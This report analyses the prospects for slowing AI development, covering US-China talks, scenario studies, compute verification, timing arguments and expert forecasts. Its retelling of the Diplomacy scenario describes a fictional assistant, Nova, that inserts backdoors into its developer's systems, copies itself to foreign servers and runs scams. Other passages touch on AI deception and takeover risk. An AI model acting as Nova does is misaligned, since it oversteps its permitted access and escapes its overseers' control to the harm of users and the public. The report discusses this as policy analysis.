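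Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development. Two days before the Shenzhen summit ended, public statements still did not explain who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

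BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November to set "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. The United States had tightened its chip controls just before the meeting. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI.

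Rivals can set up a warning channel years before they agree to real limits. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty restricting nuclear tests that August, but they did not limit the number of their long-range missiles until 1972.

### How Diplomacy reaches a treaty

In the Diplomacy scenario, countries come closer to controlling AI together than in any other CFG scenario. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) describes it year by year.

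The trigger is an accident in late 2027. FrontierAI, the same fictional company as in Plateau, has released Nova, a personal assistant with millions of users. Months earlier, while helping engineers improve security, Nova inserted backdoors into the company's systems. When a user presses it to make quick profits from cryptocurrency, it finds one of these backdoors, copies itself to rented servers abroad and starts running scams. The copies collect only about $140,000 before the company and the American military shut them down, but the public is badly frightened.

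The American president asks companies to pause further releases. At a summit in Washington in early 2028, governments agree to jointly fund safety research and discuss an inspection agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Work on more capable models then resumes. In February 2029 the most cautious American company announces that it can no longer make its newest model safe enough to release. It asks both governments to ban more capable models, including those that companies use only internally, because people could lose control of a system during training.

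The presidents use a hotline, set up after the Nova accident, to negotiate a weaker agreement. Both countries forbid their companies to release more capable models to the public, improve security at data centres and ban open-weight models trained with more than 10^27 arithmetic operations. Neither bans development inside companies, because each fears that the other would continue in secret and the technology for checking isn't ready.

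The 2029 agreement slows adoption but does not restrict development. Its terms are easy to check because anyone can see whether a company has released a model. However, it also keeps the newest models away from outside safety researchers, who have to test their ideas on weaker systems.

The two endings differ mainly in whether safety research succeeds. In Licensed Utopia, researchers learn to detect when an AI system is deceiving them. The United States, the EU, China and dozens of other countries then sign a treaty in 2031. Companies need a licence to develop advanced models, must keep within a capability limit and must accept inspections by the IAEA. They also pay a 25% AI tax, and the member countries share the revenue. The members review the capability limit every year and can raise it by a supermajority vote. In 2032, a country outside the treaty tries and fails to steal a model, but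 investigators discover that two researchers were blackmailed into revealing important methods.

In Unstable Pause, safety research falls behind and models stop reasoning in text that people can read. The United States and China consider a complete halt but can't agree on how to verify it. In July 2031 the United States allows a 12-month "controlled pilot" of research agents in secure government facilities. China does the same within days, and generals on both sides treat the pilots as a race.

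Diplomacy therefore offers less support for a slow future than its name suggests. Capabilities keep advancing in both endings, and the first international limit on development comes about four years after the accident, only after researchers have solved much of the safety problem that made it necessary. The real governments have moved faster on one step, agreeing on a warning channel about a year before the date of Nova's breach in the story.

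### How Plan A delays superintelligence by ten years

*AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) is by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published *AI 2027*. It presents a recommendation as a story that the group considers plausible enough to aim for. In the story, the American and Chinese governments take decisive action and deliberately delay *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than any human, from 2030 to 2040. In Diplomacy, Nova's accident prompts the slowdown instead.

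The two governments don't trust each other, so they make a deal that each can verify. They keep building data centres but hold back research that would make algorithms more efficient, and they require any research that continues to be made public. Most of the remaining progress comes from additional compute, which is easier to observe than ideas. Safety researchers use the extra time to catch up, and by 2038 they have made getting AI to do what people intend a mature science. People begin to trust AI systems in 2039 and hand over control to those systems in 2040.

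People living through the delay might not feel that progress was slow, since the story describes five centuries of it in five years. That pace is a large slowdown from the group's own 2030 baseline but extremely fast by the historical standards of any other technology.

The plan's most serious technical weakness is that a better algorithm could undo it. By then the world would have far more chips than today, so a researcher who discovered a much more efficient method could produce a sudden jump in capability. One reader argued for restricting what researchers may publish. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's writers, replied that this would have some benefits but make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another reader pointed out that if only the two governments knew about such an algorithm, each could use it without the other finding out.

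A contributor to the project prefers to restrict the supply of compute while letting research on algorithms continue. He thinks this restriction could gain 15 to 30 years in many circumstances. If there were a breakthrough, fewer chips would be available to run it on. The approach would also suit a future in which data centres were already too expensive or unpopular to build, whereas Plan A would need somebody to keep paying for them.

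A consultant whom the AI Futures Project had paid to comment on drafts published three broader criticisms, at the group's request:

- The story mixes forecasts with recommendations, so readers can't tell whether the group wants people to hand over control in 2040 or merely considers it the best outcome available. The consultant would prefer a much slower handover that citizens of each country could vote on.
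- The story assumes that the United States and China will race unless a treaty stops them. Leaders may instead become cautious because AI threatens their own political position at home. Treating a race as the default could help to cause one.
- The story relies on AI becoming overwhelmingly powerful very quickly, although its effects on the world have so far been much smaller than its test results would have led people to expect.

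A reader responded to the first criticism by saying that the scenario's appendices discuss which policies are desirable and which are only plausible. Kokotajlo was sympathetic to much of the critique but denied that the group had assumed rapid progress uncritically. He pointed to his published forecasts, which had overestimated how persuasive AI would be but underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow. He also argued that speeding up AI research is itself an effect on the world, and probably the most important one.

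The events of 2026 only partly support the second criticism. American voters and local governments restricted data centres without waiting for China, so domestic politics can slow AI without a treaty. But Trump's reluctance to accept guardrails and the new chip controls are what one would expect from a government that believes it is in a race. Both explanations can be true, since a president may want to stay ahead of China while voters want data-centre construction to stop.

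### What inspectors would count

A limit on development requires *verification*, which is how each party checks that the others are keeping the agreement. Algorithms leave few physical traces, so most proposals start with chips. *The Closing Window*, published by Peter Barnett in August 2026, describes one such system, which would forbid training runs above a set amount of compute but let people keep using existing models. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier development.

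| What inspectors check | How they could check it | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | Records and visits at the few factories that make them | A secret factory, or one in a country outside the agreement |
| Existing chips | Sales records; in future chips, a device that reports their location | Smuggled chips and stockpiles at military sites |
| Data centres | Satellite images, power connections and visits | Small sites that look like ordinary buildings |
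| Training runs | Monitoring devices on the chips | Runs split among many sites, or disguised as ordinary use |
| Research | Interviews with leading researchers | Secret government programmes and discoveries by AI systems |
| Trained models | Logs and security inspections | Copies, since the largest open-weight models fit in about a terabyte |

A rough calculation shows why large runs are easier to find. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about what an Nvidia H100 achieves in a well-run training job. A run of 10^27 operations, the limit on open-weight models in Diplomacy, would take 100,000 such chips about 290 days. They would draw roughly 150 megawatts, enough for more than 100,000 American homes. A thousand hidden chips would need only about 1.5 megawatts, but in a year they could perform about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, around one-eightieth of the limit.

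If countries doubted the monitoring devices, they could switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that the chips have no power. This would be much more convincing, but it would end the ordinary use of AI on those chips. A government that had promised voters they could keep their existing AI tools might refuse.

*The Closing Window* cites the START nuclear arms treaties as evidence that rivals can accept intrusive inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors visit missile bases despite deep distrust. This precedent gives some reason to think that rivals could agree to AI inspections, but less reason to think that the inspections would work, because AI models can be copied onto another country's computers and are therefore harder to count than missiles.

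It is particularly hard to prove that a forbidden model has been deleted. Developers save many versions during training and spread them over many chips, so even an honest government could not show that no copy remained. *The Closing Window* therefore concludes that an agreement should prevent countries from training dangerous models in the first place. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

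### Why restraint becomes harder with time

Barnett identifies 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI. He considers four reversible, such as a refusal to allow inspections, and six difficult to reverse, such as the spread of untracked chips. The other five are almost impossible to reverse: better algorithms, new methods that need much less compute, and the creation, release or escape of a catastrophically dangerous model.

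*The Closing Window* cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the lower rate, it would take about four years before a one-year run on the thousand hidden chips in the example could match what 10^27 operations achieve today. At the higher rate, it would take about 13 months. An agreement would therefore have to keep lowering its compute limit and inspecting smaller and smaller sites.

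Slower progress would give governments more time. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, halving the growth of research compute eventually also halves the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, so the four years would become about eight. This estimate holds only if researchers don't respond to the compute shortage by concentrating on efficiency, and a company that couldn't afford more chips would have a strong reason to do that.

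Local opposition to data centres, even when it comes from concern about AI, could also make a later treaty harder to verify and enforce. A developer that can't get permission for one huge site may train a model across several smaller ones, and every improvement in distributed training also helps anyone trying to evade inspectors.

The system in *The Closing Window* lets people keep using existing models because Barnett judges them not to be catastrophically dangerous. But his definition of a dangerous model includes one that could substantially help develop a more dangerous successor. METR staff estimated later in 2026 that AI probably explained most of the recent acceleration in research at Anthropic. If the newest models already meet the definition, governments would have to monitor how people use AI as well as how companies train it, which is much harder.

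Nobody knows where the point of no return lies, so Barnett concludes that governments should act early by tracking chips, keeping chip manufacturing concentrated, developing monitoring devices and requiring companies to report what their models can do. He thinks the burden would be small. That is reasonable for reporting, but limiting direct sales of chips to small buyers would make universities and start-ups more dependent on large cloud companies. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts saw the latest export controls as a threat to the fragile détente between the United States and China. Export controls also give China a stronger reason to build its own chip factories, which would make the supply chain less concentrated.

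### How high costs help, and when they don't

When AI development is expensive, few organisations can afford it, which makes arms control easier. A company that spends $10 billion on a data centre needs lenders, builders, a power supply and tens of thousands of advanced chips, all of which leave records. A government that wanted a second, secret project would have to pay for all of these again.

Battleships had similar advantages for arms control. In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their fleets, partly because taxpayers disliked the cost of a naval race. The treaty had no inspections, since battleships took years to build in well-known shipyards. It stopped a great deal of construction, but the navies then competed to build cruisers, which the treaty had not limited in number. Japan announced at the end of 1934 that it would leave. An agreement that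 counted only the largest training runs could likewise push developers towards better algorithms or running models for longer to get better answers.

High training costs also protect an agreement only temporarily, because matching the current frontier model gets cheaper every year, even though the next one may be very expensive. If algorithms become three times as efficient and chips one and a half times as good each year, as in Genewein and colleagues' trend, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $11 million in three years. If both rates of improvement halved on a logarithmic scale, it would cost about $105 million, which is still too much for most criminals but not for most governments.

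A financial crash could undo some of the advantage. If the owners of data centres went bankrupt, they might sell chips cheaply to buyers in many countries. Inspectors would then have more places to search and less money to do it. Governments could reduce this problem by requiring bankrupt owners to register their buyers. A slump would also delay the replacement of old chips with new ones that have built-in monitoring. In CFG's Arms Race scenario, a proposed pause fails because neither country can verify it, and in one ending the best hope of stability is to replace existing chips with tamper-proof ones over two years.

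### Whether a slowdown makes agreement more likely

Slower progress could make governments less willing to agree to arms control because AI would seem less dangerous. In the Plateau scenario, talk of an arms race fades once officials conclude that AI won't give anyone a decisive military advantage. Countries still cooperate on a voluntary framework against biological threats, but they have little reason to let rivals inspect their data centres. A government in a recession may also hesitate to put new limits on one of its largest industries.

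On the other hand, each country would give up less by accepting a limit. If neither expected to build superintelligence within a few years, neither would have to fear that a short delay would let the other win permanently. They would also give up almost nothing by signing a limit that applied only to training runs no company could afford. But an agreement made in a slump would be harder to keep than to reach, because the United States might want to leave once investors returned and the limit started to matter.

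Public objection would help arms control more if it slowed AI development in both the United States and China, but China's leaders can ignore or suppress it more easily than American leaders can. Suppose American voters stopped most new data centres while China continued to build. China would already have the American slowdown it might have wanted from a treaty, so it could refuse to accept inspections in return. American negotiators could offer to lift the restrictions only if Congress, states and towns agreed.

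American law is a further obstacle. A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting. A president can make some agreements without the Senate, but the next president can usually abandon them. China would have to consider whether an American promise would survive an election, particularly if the agreement was meant to last until 2040.

An accident could quickly change what both governments were willing to accept, as it does in Diplomacy. They would then have to rely on whatever verification methods already existed. Chip records and monitoring devices take years to put in place, but neither country has to stop training models to start on them. Countries would give up relatively little by doing this work in a slow period, but few politicians would see it as urgent then.

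## Would slower AI development be better or worse?

A slowdown gives people more time to make AI safer and prepare for its effects, but it also delays its benefits. Which matters more depends largely on how people use the time and how dangerous the next systems would have been without the slowdown.

### What people could do with more time

Safety researchers have the most direct use for extra time. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that developers need enough time at each stage to make sure the AI they build next won't destroy humanity. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which warned that AI might start improving too fast for anyone to understand or control. According to the text republished by Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic,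 they think society "may need the option to buy time" and lacks the tools to do so, but they didn't ask for an immediate slowdown.

Extra time makes AI safer only if safety research is productive. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) distinguishes two risks. The risk from having a model in use builds up every month, while the risk from training a more capable one depends on the size of the step in capability, not on how long it takes. If developers take twice as long to make the same progress, people live with each model for longer, and each new step is as dangerous as before. Under these assumptions, slowing down without better safety methods increases the total risk.

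Gan's scenario starts with AI that can fully automate software engineering and ends with AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly every mental task. Development at full speed takes 18 months, with a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control of AI. That chance could fall to 8% if a developer puts all its compute into safety research before resuming development and finishes no more than a year late, but customers would lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. These numbers illustrate the argument and aren't forecasts. The 75% comes from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk.

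Developers can also do more safety research without slowing down. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) considers taking the extra compute from customers while keeping the same development schedule. In the same scenario, this reduces the risk by about a third, from 75% to 51%, and customers lose 11.5% of their AI services during the 18 months.

A slowdown could also help lawmakers, because rules written during a slow period stay current for longer. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worried that early government measures were at least a year behind AI's progress.

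Workers would benefit if employers adopted AI more gradually. If a firm's need for accountants halves over ten years, it can mostly wait for people to retire, but if it halves over two years, the firm will probably dismiss some. In GO-Science's Slow Burn scenario, AI displaces mainly junior and routine workers, and some firms just hire fewer people rather than dismiss staff. In its Transformation Economy scenario, where progress continues, AI displaces a large proportion of office and professional workers by 2030. But even in Slow Burn, people who lose their jobs often take large pay cuts and few new kinds of job appear, so they would still need retraining or financial help.

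### What the conditional forecasts show

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026. For two possible worlds, AI experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. In the slow world, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

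The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% in the slow world and 1% in the rapid one. By 2050 the estimates were 1% and 5%, and by 2100 they were 2% and 10%. The experts also expected less crime in the slow world. Their median forecast for cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 was $46 billion with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress.

The experts estimated how dangerous the world would be if AI turned out to be slow, whatever the reason, so these estimates don't show that slowing AI would reduce the risk by a factor of five or twelve. In many slow futures, AI is hard to improve, so nobody can build a very dangerous system. If developers do know how to build one, a ban might leave much more risk.

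A calculation with invented numbers shows how large the difference could be. Suppose an expert thinks that nine in ten slow futures result from a technical limit and have a 0.05% risk of catastrophe by 2030, while the rest result from a badly enforced ban and have a 0.35% risk. The expert's estimate for a slow world would be 0.08%, the same as the survey's median, even though the risk is seven times as high under the ban as under the technical limit.

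The slow and rapid worlds probably differ in other ways. For example, intense competition between countries could both speed AI up and make war more likely, and slowing AI down wouldn't necessarily end the competition.

Part of the difference in 2030 may also be a matter of timing, because an AI system that doesn't exist until 2040 can't kill anyone before then. The forecasts for 2100 are more informative. The gap is still fivefold, so the experts apparently don't think a slow start only delays the same danger. In their written comments, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving less time to adapt. This expert opinion supports a causal effect but doesn't show how large it is. The survey also covered only harms, and the institute planned to ask about AI's benefits in the next round.

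### Bostrom's argument about timing

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that delay does great harm because about 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that superintelligence might cure. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. The patient may gain by waiting for a better surgeon, but could die in the meantime.

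Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could extend this to 1,400 by keeping everyone's death rate as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If the only choice were to launch superintelligence now or never, launching would increase life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone, x, satisfied:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

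This holds for any risk below about 97%. But people can also wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let p be the risk today and r the rate at which it falls. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence and m₁ the rate after it. The wait that maximises life expectancy is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch immediately. Roughly, waiting another year is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of catastrophe by more than the share of people who would die during that year.

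Carlsmith accepts this way of reasoning but thinks Bostrom's death rate is too high. Bostrom uses 2.5% a year, which corresponds to 40 remaining years of life. Carlsmith points out that about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. He also considers the future of humanity as a whole. The risk of waiting is then that something other than AI, such as an engineered pandemic, destroys civilisation first. He puts the chance of that at about 0.1% a year.

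The table shows the results of Bostrom's equation for all three rates, starting from a 50% risk of catastrophe. The last row is based on the assumption that superintelligence would remove the other threats to civilisation.

| Yearly risk while waiting | AI risk falls by 1% of its level each year | Falls by 10% | Falls by 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (Bostrom, people alive today) | No wait | 9 years | 4 years |
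| 0.75% (Carlsmith, people alive today) | 26 years | 20 years | 6 years |
| 0.1% (Carlsmith, civilisation) | 170 years | 38 years | 8 years |

The death rate therefore matters a great deal unless safety research is very fast. Carlsmith's 0.75% is more accurate for a delay of a few years. The death rate would rise as today's population aged, so the right figure for a delay of 10 or 20 years lies between his and Bostrom's. The longest waits in the table are less believable because they depend on safety research improving at the same rate for decades. Carlsmith concludes that in a well-coordinated world, a delay of at least a few years, and perhaps quite a bit longer, would probably be worthwhile.

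Besides disputing Bostrom's numbers, Häggström argues in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom should have counted future generations. He also thinks most people would not accept a substantial risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for a chance to live to 1,000, and he wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom acknowledges that he left future generations for later work and that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. But Häggström's point about preferences applies even if only people alive today are counted. Bostrom's basic calculation also treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 97% of people, and many people would refuse both.

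Bostrom notes that, among people alive today, the old, sick and poor have more to gain from an early launch than the young, healthy and comfortable. A delay that raises the average person's life expectancy could still deprive an 80-year-old of their only chance of a cure.

The timing of a delay may matter as much as its length. Bostrom expects safety research to be most productive once developers have a system that is nearly ready to launch, because researchers can then test the system itself. He would therefore move quickly until that point and then pause for months or a few years. On this view, a shortage of money or data centres in 2027 would slow AI too early. The AI Futures Project agrees that extra time is more useful at the later stage, but warns that a government that plans to slow development later may change its mind, or may recognise the right moment only after developers have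 passed it.

Some benefits of AI don't require superintelligence, because companies and hospitals could keep finding uses for existing models. Bostrom doubts that AI systems just short of superintelligence would quickly reduce death rates, because new medicines must go through clinical trials. A short delay in frontier AI development would probably lead to far fewer than 170,000 extra deaths a day, unless superintelligence were already close.

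### How a slowdown could backfire

A downturn could reduce safety research. In Slow Burn, companies that cut investment also spend less on safety. GO-Science still gives that future a fairly high score for security, mainly because AI helps defenders keep up with attackers. But the scenario's AI is also less capable. If progress later resumed, developers would have new capabilities to control and fewer experienced safety researchers to help.

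GO-Science warns that slower progress could make a later breakthrough more surprising. In its outlook to 2040, developers keep looking for new designs that rely less on adding compute. If they succeed, organisations may have had longer to prepare, or may have stopped preparing because AI no longer seemed urgent.

Chips can also accumulate during a pause. Suppose a developer at the start of Gan's 18-month scenario stops improving its models for a year while its compute doubles every six months, leaving it with four times as much. If four times the compute makes research twice as fast, the work that would have taken 18 months takes about 11. The final system arrives about five months late, but people have seven fewer months to react during the most dangerous period.

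Gan's developer instead uses the extra chips to do more safety research. After a year's pause, it needs only an eighth of its compute, rather than half, to repeat the original schedule. The same chips could therefore make the next stage safer or more dangerous, depending on whether anyone can stop developers from using all of them to go faster.

Algorithmic ideas are harder to control than chips. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could catch up in a little over two years if the leader paused. He expects algorithms to improve more slowly during a pause, but secret projects would still narrow the gap.

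A pause in one country could also let another take the lead. GO-Science thinks slower progress makes it more likely that China will overtake the United States. In Slow Burn, companies compete more on price and on building infrastructure, which suits China's strengths in energy and manufacturing. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads by about four to eight months, but that China would need around a year to catch up if American development stopped. Chinese developers would slow down too, because they learn a lot from American models and algorithms.

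Chinese developers might be at least as careful as American ones, but a narrower lead would leave the Americans less time for safety work. Carlsmith also worries about authoritarian governments using AI to gain permanent military dominance. He doesn't conclude that countries must always race. In his example, a government expects a 50% chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. It has a reason to race if the rival is racing, but if the rival holds back, racing raises the risk from 10% to 50%. A government that doesn't believe in the danger won't hold back for this reason.

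Rules that slow AI could give someone too much power. Bostrom fears that enforcing a pause might require strong surveillance, and Carlsmith fears a single international project or a dominant military power. But rapid progress brings similar risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that, with rapid progress, two more of the eight largest economies that are now democracies would become authoritarian by 2040.

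### Why the cause of the slowdown matters

A fall in the market, public refusal or a negotiated limit could each delay the same AI system by the same number of years, but with very different results.

| | Market fall | Public refusal | Negotiated limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls development | The large companies that survive, and governments that can pay | Voters, councils and courts where people object; companies elsewhere | The governments that signed |
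| Safety research | Probably shrinks | Changes little unless a law requires more | Can grow if the agreement requires it |
| Chips and ideas | Fewer new chips; research turns to cheaper methods | Building moves elsewhere; research continues | Both can accumulate unless the agreement covers them |
| What ends the slowdown | Investors return | Laws or public opinion change | Governments agree to resume, or one leaves |

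After a market fall, AI development speeds up again when investors expect a profit, which has little to do with whether researchers have solved the safety problems. If many start-ups fail, as in Slow Burn, the survivors are also likely to have a larger share of the market. Governments could use a slump to rent idle chips for safety research and hire researchers who had lost their jobs, but they would have to find the money while tax revenue was falling.

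Public refusal has a better claim to the consent Häggström wants, at least where people vote, but it is also crude. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, a think-tank report, warns that a political backlash could lead to poorly reasoned measures such as broad bans on new data centres. Such a ban wouldn't fund safety research, and it would block a data centre for running medical software as readily as one for training a frontier model. Bostrom thinks a moratorium is more likely to last too long if it grows out of a general movement against AI than if officials adopt it for practical reasons.

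A negotiated limit lets governments decide how developers use the extra time. The AI Futures Project suggests rules that could begin in the United States and later extend to other countries. Companies might have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research, and publish the results. In the project's example, limits based on safety assessments reduce the risk of an AI takeover from 75% to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. An agreement between the two countries could gain years instead of months, but if it collapsed, the chips they had built up could lead to very fast progress.

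A negotiated limit won't necessarily increase safety research either. The AI Futures Project's simplest option is a temporary pause in which companies use all their compute to serve customers. Governments could introduce it quickly, because inspectors wouldn't have to tell safety research from other research. But it would leave no compute for safety experiments, and people would keep using the existing models despite any danger they posed.

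## How likely is a slow future, and how have slow forecasts fared?

Few forecasters have estimated how likely ethical concern or cost is to slow AI. Most predict only the pace of progress, whatever its causes. Their forecasts still show how much slowing experts expect, and the last two years provide a first test of their accuracy.

### Three worlds in 2030

The most detailed expert forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. The institute's estimates of catastrophic risk in slow and rapid worlds came from the same panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its first three surveys. The 339 experts include highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at frontier AI companies and policy specialists. The institute wanted people policymakers would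 be likely to consult, so the panel isn't a random sample of the field. The institute also surveys members of the public and "superforecasters", who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments.

The experts read descriptions of three possible worlds at the end of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. In the slow world, AI is a capable assistant. It can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, but it rarely finds workable new solutions to difficult problems, and scientific breakthroughs still come almost entirely from human-run laboratories. In the rapid world, AI outcompetes any human software engineer, does years of research in days or weeks and develops new cures for cancer by itself.

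These worlds differ in how far AI has developed, not how widely it is used. A capable system would still count if the law kept it out of hospitals. But an ability counts only if the computing costs no more than a human professional's salary for the same time, so a world full of brilliant but very expensive AI could count as slow.

Experts on average gave 28% to the slow world and 23% to the rapid one, leaving 49% for the moderate one. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists mostly gave similar forecasts. The institute originally presented the 28% and 23% as probabilities, and many readers probably remember them that way.

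### Why 28% is not a probability

The survey asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, in 2030, choose each world as the best match for reality. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”*, compares this to an election forecast. A candidate predicted to win 55% of the vote could have a much higher than 55% chance of winning.

The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows how far apart the two numbers can be. To adapt one of titotal's examples, suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it happens, 90% of panelists will say so, but if it doesn't, 20% will still say that it did. The expert should then predict a share of:

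0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 36%

By the same arithmetic, an expert who assumed those error rates and predicted that 28% of panelists would choose the slow world would believe its chance was about 11%. An expert who assumed that panelists never made mistakes would put the chance at 28%. The survey had no question about how reliable the experts thought their colleagues were, so nobody can convert the published shares into probabilities.

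Some experts probably answered the simpler question instead. The description of the three worlds was more than three pages long, and one superforecaster later admitted misreading the question. If most people made that mistake, 28% might be close to what they believed.

Within a few weeks, the institute corrected its report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid world. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* has the same correction. The institute defended the question by arguing that it can score the forecasts against panelists' votes in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "really" slow. It also replied that the error had no large effect on the report's five main findings, because each rests on several pieces of evidence. Both points are fair, but the institute could easily have done what titotal suggested, which was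 to ask for the probability directly and then add a question that can be scored.

Bouchard also complained that the survey offered no world slower than the slow one, and that a list starting with fairly capable AI may push people towards expecting more progress. The correction doesn't address this. One of the report's writers replied that the wording "best matching" covers slower worlds too, and that some panelists thought the slow world had already arrived. Bouchard, by contrast, considered it extremely ambitious for 2030.

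By late 2026, parts of the slow world were out of date. METR's 27-hour time horizon is well past the slow world's eight-hour software job, although METR's tasks are tidier than freelance work. The slow world's household robots, which can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, are not out of date. For 2030 to resemble the slow world closely, AI would have to become worse at mathematics and software than it was in 2026. The panel's 28% is therefore a poor guide to the chance that progress will slow from its present level.

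### What the panel expected in 2026

The panel answered another set of questions between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercial system that beats 90% of professionals at nearly all the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system can meet this definition while costing up to five times as much as human labour.

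The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a one-in-four chance of 2039 or earlier. Multiplying by 80% to account for the chance that it doesn't happen gives roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, and moves the even-odds date to the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because medians from different questions don't combine exactly.

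The time-horizon forecasts imply a large slowdown after 2026. At an 80% success rate, the best model had a horizon of 1.5 hours when the survey began. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling about every seven months, close to the long-run trend. But the median expert saw only a 50% chance of reaching eight hours by 2030. Getting from 3.4 hours to eight takes about 1.2 doublings, so each doubling after 2026 would take around two and a half to three years.

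The experts may have expected progress to hit a limit, or they may not have checked their two answers against each other. Superforecasters expected a much milder slowdown, with a horizon of eight hours in 2028. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with an 80% horizon of three hours and six minutes. That was close to the experts' forecast for the whole of 2026, and it came in under three weeks.

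The institute also asked what might enable or block AGI by 2040, but it doesn't rank regulation, public opposition or cost in its summary. An older forecast quantifies some of these factors.

### Ten probabilities multiplied together

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) was an entry in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. Sanders worked at OpenAI, and Allyn-Feuer led AI products at the drug company GSK. They listed ten things that would all have to happen for transformative AGI to arrive by 2043, estimated the chance of each given that the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the estimates together.

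| What must happen by 2043 | Their estimate | Final result if this were certain |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 0.7% |
| AI learns faster than humans do | 40% | 1.0% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 2.5% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 0.7% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% | 0.9% |
| Human regulation doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.6% |
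| AI itself doesn't cause a delay, for example by advising caution | 90% | 0.4% |
| Wars don't derail it | 70% | 0.6% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% | 0.4% |

The product of the ten estimates is 0.4%. The last column shows the effect of raising one estimate to 100% while keeping the others the same. Running cost matters most by far, while removing any chance of regulation hardly changes the product.

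The 16% for running cost comes from a comparison with the brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second, and they are 80% confident that AGI would need between a ten-thousandth of that and ten thousand times as much. They think computers are about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains and will improve by a factor of 100 at most within 15 years. Computers would then still be about 1,000 times less cost-efficient, so AGI would be cheap enough only if it needed less than a thousandth of the brain's computation. Assuming a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with their 80% range, the chance of that is about 17%, close to their 16%. If their estimate for the brain were a thousand times too high, the chance would be about 50% and the final result 1.2%.

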